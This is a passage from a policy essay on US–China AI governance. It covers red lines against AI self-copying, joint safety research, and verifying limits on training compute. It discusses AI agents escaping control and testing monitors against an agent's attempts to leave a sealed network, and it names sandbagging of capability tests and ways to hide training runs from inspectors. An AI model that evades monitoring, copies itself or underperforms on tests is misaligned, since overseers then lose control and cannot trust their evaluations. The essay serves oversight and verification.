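A precise red line can also miss the danger that worries people. One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from that danger. The copying rule, for example, would not cover a model that made itself far more capable without leaving its developer's computers. The "improve" half of the Beijing line was meant to cover that case, but another participant noted that even a compiler, which turns a programmer's code into machine instructions, involves some self-improvement. American companies also increasingly use AI to develop its successors, so the US government would scrutinize any wording that might forbid this.

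### Whether to wait for trust

Support for agreed red lines does not always extend to civilian AI. Sun Chenghao (2026), in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, calls mutually acceptable red lines "crucial" when discussing AI in nuclear command and control. He would extend the principle of human control to other strategic weapons, starting in unofficial dialogue because the scope is still unclear. For civilian AI, including the risk of losing control of it, he instead recommends common ways of classifying and assessing risks.

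Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, goes further and wants the AI Dialogue to become a crisis management mechanism in which the two governments define red lines on AI-enabled hacking, biosecurity, autonomous military escalation, model theft and use by non-state actors. Someone would still have to write a specific red line for each of these topics.

MacCarthy and Schonander respond that Triolo's proposal exceeds what the next phase of talks can reasonably deliver. They would wait for trust to develop and do not want the talks to aim even for shared norms. R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* also warns against binding commitments and verifiable metrics, but it accepts voluntary norms. By that standard, the sentence on copying might be acceptable, but the 1,000-run threshold would not be.

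Arguments over the wording of red lines could take up time that testers need for comparing methods. This is a more serious risk than leaking technology. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) counts defining red lines among the nontechnical topics that are less likely to help China's AI development.

A red line requires more trust the more a government could gain by secretly crossing it. A limit on military hacking would require a great deal of trust. A ban on copying AI systems without approval from the people responsible for them would require much less, since a company or an army has little use for an AI system it cannot find or switch off. A red line limited to such copying would therefore resemble the Lima pledge, which MacCarthy and Schonander themselves hold up as a model.

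Before the September talks, the Center for American Progress, a centre-left American think tank, wanted loss of control on the agenda. It asked the two sides to define a "genuine security threat" from frontier AI and asked the presidents to issue a joint statement on the subject. It took the phrase from a post by China's state broadcaster, which demanded that such threats be distinguished from mere technological competition and that Washington show its rules worked equally well on American companies. The September summit produced the warning channel that the think tank had also requested, but the published outcomes include neither the definition nor the joint statement.

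Beijing seems willing to discuss loss of control. In July Xi called for measures to "forestall loss of control", according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing*, three American researchers and policy practitioners who raised the risk in China in April say they found a basis for structured talks. The Center for American Progress thinks China's leaders probably fear an uncontrolled American model more than a Chinese one, but notes that Chinese writers use "loss of control" in many different senses. That ambiguity is a good reason to begin with copying, because investigators can look for a copy on a computer without first agreeing on what control means.

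American agreement is more doubtful than Chinese agreement. Bessent said on 8 September that the United States could not pause AI development because China would not. That objection doesn't apply to a red line on copying, which would not require a pause, but the Trump administration may still refuse because it dislikes rules and resists curbs.

### What a declaration could do without enforcement

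The best evidence that an unenforced promise can shape domestic rules comes from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, where 27 countries and the European Union signed a statement and 16 developers made voluntary safety commitments. Companies have since published frameworks that set capability thresholds for stronger safeguards or a pause, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had already published such frameworks in 2023, so the summit probably did more to spread the practice than to create it.

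UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics is a less encouraging precedent. It called for a ban on using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance, and all 193 member states adopted it, including China. China nevertheless remains the top exporter of surveillance equipment, according to the Center for American Progress. The difference may be that developers at Seoul had to write down their own thresholds, while UNESCO's members could interpret the wording as they liked. A US–China declaration would have a better chance if both governments also told their testers to add the copying test to evaluations they already run.

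In a crisis, a declaration could give officials something specific to ask about. If a Chinese power company found a copy of an American AI agent on its servers, Chinese officials could ask who had approved the copy and where the others were, without first accusing Washington of an attack. The US–Soviet naval agreement worked a little like this in 1980, when American officers could take a list of specific violations to the yearly review. But agreed rules do not help much when the behaviour is deliberate. Chinese pilots flew dangerously close to American aircraft despite such rules.

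A joint declaration of red lines could make an accident worse by turning a company's mistake into a government's broken promise. The declaration should therefore say that a government keeps its promise if it promptly reports a company's breach and makes the company stop.

A public red line may also make a restraint harder to abandon openly. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to remove limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons from a $200 million US military contract. More than a thousand Google and OpenAI employees then signed a letter urging their own companies to keep the same limits, according to the Global Call's organisers. The limits were set by one company rather than agreed between states, but they gave people at other companies something specific to defend.

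The 2015 agreement on commercial hacking is a closer but less reassuring comparison. It allowed American officials to accuse China in 2018 of breaking its word, but the accusation mattered less to Beijing during a trade war.

An American company that abandoned a red line would probably face criticism from its own staff, reporters and members of Congress, while a Chinese company would answer mainly to Beijing. Americans who fear one-sided restraint will object to this imbalance, with good reason if the red line forbids something profitable. They have less to fear from a ban on AI systems copying themselves without approval, because companies cannot sell those copies.

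## Joint research on AI safety

A promise about self-copying would be easier to keep if scientists had a reliable way to stop an AI agent from copying itself, or at least to detect when it did. Both countries would benefit from that research, whoever did it. But Lee's *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026) does not list joint research among the AI results of the September summit.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) divides cooperation into coordination and collaboration. In coordination, the parties acknowledge a shared view or pursue the same goal separately, as the signatories of the 2024 Seoul statement did. In collaboration, they do the work together, as American and British government institutes did when they tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release in 2024. Collaboration is riskier because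 each side has to give the other access to its work.

### Four risks of working with a rival

Bucknall and colleagues identify four ways in which safety research with a rival could backfire:

- It could make AI more capable everywhere. In one common safety technique, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model on the ratings. This also makes the model more useful.
- It could help the rival more than it helps the country in the lead.
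- It could expose secrets outside AI. Researchers who estimate what an AI attack would do to a power grid need to know the grid's weak points.
- It could give someone a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

They consider these risks in four areas of research: verification mechanisms, protocols, infrastructure and evaluations. Verification mechanisms are technical ways to check claims about a model or a data centre. Protocols are agreed procedures, such as rules for what an incident report should contain. Infrastructure means shared computers and software.

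Verification mechanisms and protocols are probably easier for rivals to work on together than evaluations. Writing a protocol reveals little because it mostly means setting down what both sides already know. However, governments try to steer international standards to suit their own companies. Evaluations are harder because testers use techniques that draw out a model's best performance, and a developer can use the same techniques to improve its product. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" raised scores on many tests, and some developers now build that instruction in.

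### Verification research and a shared computing cluster

American and Chinese researchers could develop a method for checking whether a developer trained a model on the data it declared. The developer could save a copy of the model at intervals during training and record the data used in between. A checker would pick a few intervals at random, repeat the training for each and compare the result with the next saved copy. Different chips give slightly different results, so the researchers would have to work out how close a match to expect. They could do this work on a small open-weight model.

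The table compares that project with a shared computing cluster, on which scientists from both countries would run large safety experiments.

| Risk | Method for checking training data | Shared computing cluster |
|---|---|---|
| More capable AI everywhere | Low, because repeating old training doesn't improve a model | Moderate, because the same machines can train better models, though plenty of others exist |
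| Helping the rival more | Low, because both sides get the same method | High if it gives Chinese researchers chips that they can't buy |
| Exposing other secrets | Low on an open-weight model | Moderate if engineers build on existing national systems |
| A chance to do harm | One side could hide a flaw that lets it pass a false claim | Users could train harmful models or tamper with the system |

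Publishing the code and paying outsiders to find flaws in it would reduce the last risk for the checking method. The third risk is low only while researchers are developing the method. Using it on a commercial frontier model could expose the training data, which the developer would want to keep secret. Methods that rely on special hardware could also require detailed knowledge of the other side's chips.

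A project's category is therefore a rough guide to how safe the project is to share. Some infrastructure is safer to share than some verification research. For example, Inspect, the British government's software for testing models, probably reveals nothing sensitive.

After the escapes of 2026, the most useful joint project might be testing the programs that supervise AI agents, which Bucknall and colleagues also class as infrastructure. American and Chinese researchers could put an open-weight agent on a sealed network, give it reasons to leave, and record how often the supervising program detected its attempts. They would have to be careful about publishing the methods that worked, but they wouldn't need access to either country's best models.

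Bucknall and colleagues compare only the risks of different areas and leave the benefits to later research. The missing comparison of benefits matters for protocols, which are low-risk partly because they produce little new knowledge.

### The nuclear precedents

In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. An unauthorised Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

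Some AI safety techniques, such as a rule for cutting off an agent's network access, may be equally easy to separate from the technology they protect. Others change how the model behaves, so explaining them fully means explaining part of how to build a good model. The sharing of the launch locks was also one-way, so it is a better precedent for an American laboratory publishing a safety method than for a joint project.

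American and Soviet scientists collaborated in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. The Americans measured the force of a Soviet nuclear test on Soviet territory, and the Soviets measured an American test in Nevada. The results helped the two governments settle how to check compliance with a treaty they had signed in 1974, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. Because of that limit, the scientists knew what to measure and how much precision the politicians needed. Washington and Beijing have not agreed on any such limit for AI, so researchers would be developing methods without knowing which commitment they might have to check.

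In a China Daily article that ITIF summarises, Daniel Castro takes US–Soviet work on nuclear safety as a model for joint research and red-teaming on AI. He argues that the two countries don't need to align their laws first. That is true of the research, but someone would still have to decide what to do with the results.

### The science agreement of 1979

US President Jimmy Carter and Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping signed the US–China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement on 31 January 1979, weeks after the two countries established diplomatic relations. About 30 protocols between government agencies and 40 smaller agreements accompany it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement* (2024). CSIS's *The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete* credits US–China scientific cooperation with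 helping to prevent millions of birth defects and improving the seasonal flu vaccine.

American critics think China gained more from the agreement than the United States did. In 2017, US officials identified more than 400 Chinese patents that came from projects under the agreement and brought the United States no commercial benefit. Officials on both sides praised a ten-year clean energy programme, but some American companies complained that it had helped China's electric car industry. Joint AI safety research would face the same complaint if it made Chinese models easier to sell.

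The US–China science and technology cooperation agreement lapsed in August 2024. The two governments renewed it that December for five years but narrowed it considerably. The old text encouraged work between universities, while the new one covers only work between governments. *US and China Narrow Scope of S&T Cooperation Agreement* (McKenzie, 2024) reports that the new agreement is limited to basic research and excludes work on developing critical and emerging technologies. Those include AI, according to the Associated Press' *U.S. updates science pact with PRC to reflect security threats*. The remaining fields include climate, oceanography and the collection of flu data, according to Beijing Review, a Chinese state magazine.

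An American official could argue that stopping an agent from escaping is not "developing" AI, but few would want to, since even the narrowed agreement met Republican opposition, as Han and Razdan reported in the South China Morning Post. Approving any joint government research through the AI Dialogue would be simpler. University scientists can work together without either agreement, as long as they follow each country's laws.

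### What keeps researchers apart

Bucknall and colleagues found that American and Chinese researchers already collaborate on papers more than researchers from any other pair of countries. In AI safety, China overtook Britain as American researchers' main foreign partner in 2017, although most American papers had no foreign co-author.

Across science as a whole, however, joint US–Chinese papers have declined since 2018, when the US Justice Department launched its China Initiative against economic espionage. Many of the people it investigated were scientists of Chinese origin. Chinese collaboration with the European Union kept growing over the same period, which suggests that the decline resulted from US–China relations rather than a general Chinese retreat from joint work.

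Visas are one obstacle. In 2025 the State Department threatened to "aggressively revoke" Chinese students' visas. Student exchange runs almost entirely in one direction, with 124,350 Chinese graduate students in the United States in 2023 and a reported 469 American students in China, so American visa policy alone can cut off most of this contact. Americans also worry about travelling to China. The renewed science agreement says neither country should arbitrarily stop a visiting scientist from leaving, but this covers only activities under the agreement, so it wouldn't help a professor who went to Beijing to discuss AI agents.

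US export rules also apply to research within the United States. An American who shows controlled technology to a Chinese citizen may be exporting it to China, even if both work in the same California building. Published research is generally exempt, but unpublished code or technical details may not be. Universities therefore tell academics to check collaborators against sanctions lists and research topics against the Commerce Department's list of controlled items. The strongest models are even harder to study jointly because Washington has limited Mythos to approved American organisations.

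Chinese law restricts how Western charities can fund joint work. According to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026), foreign nonprofits must either register an office or work through a Chinese partner, and money for temporary projects must go through the partner's bank account. The writer Nick Corvino said independent safety researchers in China have "basically no money".

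Companies hold much of the evidence that researchers need, and they share little of it. According to a SemiAnalysis count reported by China Economic Review, very few Chinese model releases come with published safety results. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites a more favorable count by Concordia AI, in which five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety results with at least one release over the past year. The two counts can both be correct, since a company that reports on one model may release dozens of others without a report. American companies are also wary of each other. *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI only "nearly agreed" earlier in the year to stress-test each other's public models.

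### Meeting in third countries

Xiao thinks the main obstacles are political rather than technical. She wants safe venues, online or in third countries, where experts can compare methods and disagree openly. She argues that researchers should not have to worry that attending a technical discussion will make future travel harder or cause trouble for their employers. She also proposes a joint technical working group that meets regularly.

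Singapore already offers something like this. On 18–19 May 2026, days after the Beijing summit, it hosted an exchange on AI safety research. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists a steering committee that included Stuart Russell and Dawn Song of Berkeley, Andrew Yao of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, and Zhou Bowen, director of Shanghai AI Lab. They took part as individuals. Shanghai AI Lab builds models itself, but no committee member listed a company that does so as their employer. One member came from the Frontier Model Forum, which represents several American AI developers.

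Such meetings can still influence official policy. Zhou also chairs a Chinese standards group on AI safety, and at its first meeting in March he called for exploring international recognition of evaluation results, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

Meeting in a third country removes the need for an American or Chinese visa, but US export rules still apply to an American who shares controlled technology in Singapore, and scientists may still face questions when they get home. Only the two governments can protect them from those questions. They could adapt the science agreement's wording and promise, through the AI Dialogue, not to penalise anyone for attending a listed meeting and discussing published work. Scientists might not fully trust the promise, but they could show it to a university that is worried about their taking part.

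### Publishing and reading instead

Scientists in each country can instead publish their work and read the other's, which requires no visas, joint funding or access to the other side's computers. There is now much more Chinese work to read. Concordia AI counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from around 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes's account of its 2026 report. Two single months could be misleading, but the longer trend is clearly upward. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) put the average at nearly 15 a month two years earlier.

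The 2026 report also identified 28 key research groups, up from 11 in 2024. Twenty of the 28 are at universities, so the growth in papers shows that Chinese scientists take frontier risks seriously, but it is weaker evidence of how carefully Chinese companies test their products.

Separate studies can even be more convincing than a joint paper. The newsletter Import AI described Chinese tests of about 20 Chinese and Western models. The findings on biological misuse, self-replication and deception resembled those of Western laboratories. This can give some reassurance to an American official who distrusts Chinese scientists, because American researchers had reached similar results on their own. The agreement would be weaker evidence if both groups had relied on the same flawed test.

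Chinese official documents are also worth reading. In 2026, a major Chinese standards body published a 90-page report on AI agents that set out 11 threats and proposed eight standards, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. American officials would learn more about what Chinese regulators fear from a translation of this report than from prepared statements.

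Publishing is therefore a better choice than joint work for most safety research. When a safety method also improves a model, publishing has the same drawback as joint work, because everyone can read the paper. It also leaves out what companies keep private. A shared summary of the evidence can help readers on both sides start from the same facts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is one such summary, with contributors from Concordia AI and Western institutions.

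Verification tools are the main exception. If American scientists alone built the program for checking training records, Beijing would suspect a hidden flaw, and Washington would suspect a Chinese-built program. Reading the finished code would help, but each side would trust the program more if its own experts had helped choose the design and tried to cheat the program. CAISI could work on this with the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network that the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes as China's self-declared counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. A first project could use an old open-weight model, with each team submitting some false training records for the other to catch.

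## What each measure needs by way of verification

A program for checking training records would help with only a few of the measures discussed so far. A promise needs checking when one government would gain by secretly breaking it and the other would be harmed by having kept it.

Both conditions have to hold. They do for a limit on training. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that one-sided restraint could leave a state at a strategic disadvantage. They don't both hold for a commitment to keep nuclear launch decisions in human hands. If China secretly let a machine order a launch, Americans would be in more danger, but the US president's keeping that decision would not have caused the danger.

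### Sorting the measures

| Need for checks | Measure | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| None | AI Dialogue, reviews after incidents, joint research on old models | Neither side gives up anything it would secretly want back |
| None | Lima pledge; a promise to confirm any warning of attack with a separate source | A cheat would mainly endanger itself |
| None | Better protection of closed models' weights | Each side wants this for its own companies anyway |
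| None | Bans on unapproved self-copying and on unstoppable hacking agents | Neither government has much use for an agent it can't control |
| Checks itself through use | Incident channel | The victim can compare a notice with its own records |
| Checks itself through use | Exchange of test methods, and of results for open-weight models | The other side can repeat the test |
| Checks itself through use | Warnings about software flaws that already have a fix | The recipient can examine the flaw and the fix |
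| Checks itself through use | Limit on publishing model weights | A developer can't publish a model secretly |
| Worthless without inspection | Limit or pause on training | A cheat could gain a lasting lead |
| Worthless without inspection | Human involvement in every military decision | A cheat's forces could act faster |
| Worthless without inspection | Staying out of the other side's power and water networks | A cheat would keep a weapon for wartime |

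The limit on publishing weights is one of the hardest measures to agree on, even though anyone could check compliance by downloading a suspect model and testing whether it was above the limit.

Using a measure reveals only some kinds of cheating. The incident channel would show whether a notice was accurate, but not whether a government had kept quiet about an intrusion that the victim never noticed. The 2015 agreement on commercial theft met both conditions for needing checks, and American companies could do some of the checking themselves.

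Inspection is hardly realistic for the last two measures in the table, because neither country would let the other watch its military choose targets or its intelligence agencies carry out hacking operations. Bessent's narrower version of the military understanding, in which a human approves the start of a major operation, needs much less checking because leaders presumably want to make that decision themselves.

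### What outsiders could see of AI in nuclear command and control

Outsiders can read a nuclear state's laws, published doctrine and some of its purchasing notices, and can photograph its radars and communications sites from space. None of this reveals what software the officers inside use. A program that sorts radar signals might run on a few chips in a bunker that already has power and cooling, so a satellite would have nothing new to photograph.

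Baker and colleagues designed their verification methods for activities that use thousands of chips for several months, and they note that much smaller systems may be enough for narrow military purposes. Two of their methods might in principle work on smaller systems: security features inside the chips, and devices that record the data passing between them. But no government would let a rival attach a recording device to the network that carries its launch orders. Whistleblowers are also a weaker safeguard for such military programs, because only a few people would know about them.

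A government could choose to demonstrate its procedures, for example by inviting foreign officers to a mock command post and showing them that a launch order needs physical action by two people. The visitors would learn that the procedure existed, but not whether the real post followed it or whether software had written the assessment that the leader read before giving the order. A software update could also change the system the day after they left.

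Bucknall and colleagues describe the Lima agreement as also keeping AI out of nuclear command and control, but neither government's text includes that commitment. A ban that broad would need inspections that neither military would allow.

### Finding data centres that nobody has declared

To verify a limit on training, inspectors have to confirm that known data centres are being used as their owners say, and somebody has to look for data centres that the owners haven't disclosed.

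Satellites can help with the search because AI chips produce a great deal of heat. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares sites by the number of Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, that each could hold. A site with 10,000 chips draws about 10 megawatts and fits into a building of roughly 2,000 square metres, but it needs an unusually large array of cooling towers for a building that size. At a site with 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or hotel. A site with 100 chips fits inside a 12-metre container.

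In a single open study, an image-recognition program found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. This method can be used now on large sites without the other country's permission. Because the 10-megawatt figure comes only from that study, intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

Electricity records can also help identify data centres, which draw nearly the same power day and night, unlike most offices. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates power monitoring as usable today for coarse detection, but found no published study of how often it raises false alarms. Cryptocurrency mines and some factories could cause them because their demand is similarly steady. The verifier would also need the other country's utility records, which a government hiding a data centre could withhold or alter.

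A chip registry would require each factory to record every AI chip it makes and each later owner to report where the chip is. Inspectors would then visit a random sample. This is feasible because few companies make the essential parts. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all the most advanced processors, and three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Chinese factories would also have to take part.

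Existing chips are harder to register. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming the owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for.

A trusted computer can check a chip's location by sending it a signal and timing the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a less technical check, in which an owner has to return randomly chosen chips at short notice. The paper rates this as highly effective but relatively invasive. Nobody yet uses it to enforce export rules, though existing tools would be enough to start. A trial on exported chips could prepare the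 method for a later AI agreement, but Beijing might then see the method as part of the export controls.

### Checking what declared data centres do

Records of computation would show how a company used its chips. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose four steps:

1. The company logs every job, including who ran it, on which chips and for how long.
2. It sorts the jobs into those that could make AI more capable and those that couldn't, such as serving customers.
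3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks.
4. An outside auditor checks them.

Companies could start keeping such logs soon. Dean and Larsen warn that their basic version isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, but they think extra measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat.

When the governments are rivals, the auditor would also need evidence that the logs were genuine. Repeating randomly chosen parts of a training run would help, but researchers are still working out how to catch records forged to pass that test. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) instead proposes monitoring all the data passing between a cluster of chips and the outside world. It leaves the search for hidden chips to other methods.

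The most direct evidence would come from chips that securely counted their own operations. The H100 already has counters, but its designers intended them for finding faults, and an owner could tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure metering would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If work began now, it would be in wide use between the middle of 2032 and the end of 2034.

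Inspectors can already visit a site, count the chips, check seals and review camera recordings, but they can't tell what a chip is calculating by looking at it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* concludes that, until better technology exists, inspectors would probably have to stay on site continuously or the owners would have to switch the chips off. A complete halt is easier to verify than a limit, because a chip without power isn't training anything, but it is also much harder for either government to accept.

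### Asking people and testing models

According to Baker and colleagues, whistleblower programmes and interviews are the methods closest to being ready. Staff could confidentially see what their employer had told the inspectors and then meet the inspectors alone. If all staff had these meetings, attending one would not identify anyone as an informant. Inspectors could interview several people separately about the same training run and look for contradictions.

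These methods work because big projects involve many people. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 to an early Gemini model. But a government could give a secret project to a small, closely watched team, and AI now does much of the work that once required more people. A Chinese engineer who reported a violation would be accusing the state, as would an American whose own government was cheating, and no one knows how many people would take that risk.

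Governments can also check compliance by spying, which doesn't require the other side's permission. But this can conflict with the proposals to restrain hacking. The United States might learn of a secret training run by breaking into a Chinese laboratory's network, so agreeing not to hack such networks would remove one way to verify an agreement on training.

Testing a model doesn't require access to its weights. The simplest way is to open an ordinary account and ask questions, which testers can already do with any public product. This method can't test models a company keeps for internal use, and a dishonest company might recognise the testers and give them a tamer version.

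A more secure method uses a chip feature called confidential computing. The developer supplies an encrypted model and the testers supply encrypted questions. The chip runs only a program that both sides have read beforehand, and outputs only the result. Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, expects new tools to make promises credible without exposing secrets. But the method isn't yet secure enough for rivals to use. In 2024, Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's versions of this and related technology.

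### How many chips a training run needs

The size of a training run largely determines whether satellites could find it. Developers measure size in operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. If a chip like the H100 performs about 4×10^14 useful operations a second, it performs about 3.5×10^21 in 100 days. A run of 10^26 operations would therefore need about 29,000 such chips to finish in 100 days.

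| Operations in 100 days | Chips | Power | Would satellites find a single site that nobody had disguised? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 290,000 | 290 megawatts | Almost certainly |
| 10^26 | 29,000 | 29 megawatts | Probably |
| 10^25 | 2,900 | 2.9 megawatts | Probably not |
| 10^24 | 290 | 0.29 megawatts | No |

One of the four sites that the image-recognition program missed drew 3.2 megawatts, slightly more than the run of 10^25 operations would need. Searching for a smaller site also means ruling out more unrelated buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

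A government that wanted to cheat could make a larger run harder to find in several ways. It could divide the 29,000 chips among ten sites, each about the size of the one needed for 10^25 operations, though training across distant sites is harder. It could also run 10,000 chips for about 290 days, or disguise the site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips can't be ruled out if someone is deliberately concealing them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that a state might spend billions of dollars to evade checks.

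Chip registries don't solve the problem for existing chips. If a million chips are unaccounted for, a run of 10^25 operations needs only about one in 350 of them. Company records also leave a gap. If Dean and Larsen's 6% error applied to a company with a million chips, it would cover 60,000 chips, enough for two simultaneous runs of 10^26 operations.

### What Anthropic revealed in December 2026

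On 4 December, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders had overestimated how much computing the company used for training. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and some took far fewer (IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026)). These models include some that were among the world's most capable at release.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that better methods had contributed more than extra computing to recent gains in AI capability. He thought a developer might in future stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10^26 operations, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

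Verification is a serious problem for limits on training. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. Satellites could probably detect a run of 10^27, but a limit that high would have allowed most of Anthropic's 2026 models. A limit of 10^25 might have stopped many of them, but outsiders would struggle to detect a run that broke it. The range of limits that are both enforceable and low enough to matter is shrinking.

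*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that depend on monitoring computing. But the word "most" leaves room for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10^26 operations. He put Fable 5 at about 3×10^26 and guessed that newer methods could produce a similar model with a third as many. If so, a Fable-level run would still need about 29,000 chips for 100 days, and satellites would have a good chance of finding it. Another threefold gain would cut that to about 9,600 chips, just below the number at which satellite detection becomes unreliable.

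California and New York both use 10^26 operations as the main threshold for their rules on frontier models. McCandlish said that relying on that figure had left the Hugging Face intrusion outside regulation. That matters for the incident channel, which depends on what companies report. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. A compute threshold is workable within one country, where companies report their own figures and a regulator can demand documents, but a rival government doesn't receive those reports and can't demand the documents.

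Kaplan still calls computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need a great deal of it to run experiments and produce training data. A limit on a company's total research computing would therefore restrict more than a limit on each training run. Verifying it would depend on company records, since satellite images can't show whether a data centre is running experiments or serving customers.

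### Could capability tests replace limits on computing?

One response is to limit what a model can do, regardless of the resources used to train it. The two governments could agree, for example, that no company will release or use a model that scores above a certain level on a hacking test until the model has stronger safeguards. This would address the danger more directly and would not become outdated whenever someone found a more efficient training method.

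In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories set common limits based on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied that this leaves out the second stage, in which the model learns to solve problems. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 looked more advanced than its o3 model by loss (0.876 against 0.902, where lower is better), but o3 scored higher on a combined index of ability (149 against 137). A limit based on loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the stronger model.

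Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add an index of overall ability, tests for particular dangers such as evading monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside evaluators working inside each company would check the results. He argues that companies are unlikely to make their models look weak on an ability index, because they would have to either sell a worse product or lie.

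That argument is much weaker for a secret government project, which has no customers. Its managers could train a model to do badly on the test, or never submit it. A capability test also comes after at least part of the training, when somebody could already steal or misuse the model, whereas a limit on computing can in principle stop a training run before it starts.

Tests are also becoming less reliable for the most advanced models. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in November that the abilities most relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). If a model can complete every task on a test, its score gives only a lower bound on its ability.

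Even a company that cooperates with outside evaluators withholds a great deal. Anthropic gave METR unusually broad access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. Those developers include Chinese laboratories, so a Chinese inspector could expect to see less than METR did and to publish less still.

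METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk freely. Under an agreement, evaluators in each country could likewise see the evidence and send the other government only their conclusions. That might be enough for a modest promise, such as testing every declared model before release, if each side had some confidence in the other's evaluators. It would not be enough for a limit on training, because evaluators could not report on a model they did not know about. The other government would probably need an informant or a spy to find an undeclared model trained on 2,900 chips.

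## Which measures survive disputes over chips and export controls

A measure that needs no verification can still fail if one government suspends it during a dispute over chips, or if US export law forbids something the measure depends on. The US added restrictions several times in 2026, and the two governments kept talking about AI. This suggests that meetings can survive such disputes, but it is weaker evidence about the measures, most of which don't exist yet.

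### What each side fears

Many people in Washington fear that Beijing will use safety talks to bargain for chips. Chris McGuire, who was working on AI policy at Biden's National Security Council when the two countries met in Geneva in 2024, writes in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that the United States sent technical experts to explain the gravest shared risks, while China sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. He thinks Beijing worries more about falling behind than about terrorists with dangerous models, so it sees talks as a way to get American technology. The Carnegie Endowment describes Geneva in similar terms and wants Washington to reject any "chips for safety" deal, in which the United States would ease controls in return for Chinese safety commitments.

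Geneva was only one meeting, and these accounts of it are American. The Chinese team also included officials from the science and industry ministries, not just diplomats. After the May 2026 summit, the US trade representative said that chip controls had not come up (Stan 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). Washington had licensed about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips each, but few had arrived by July, and in September Chinese customs was still blocking them. Since China is turning away chips it could buy, it is not obviously holding safety talks to get chips, though it may be holding out for the more advanced ones that Washington still refuses to sell.

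Beijing fears that "safety" is a pretext for containment. In May, Cai Cuihong warned against using AI security as an "all-purpose justification" for restrictions and listed cloud services among the things to protect, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Six months later, Washington cited national security when it restricted Chinese companies' use of computing power in foreign data centres.

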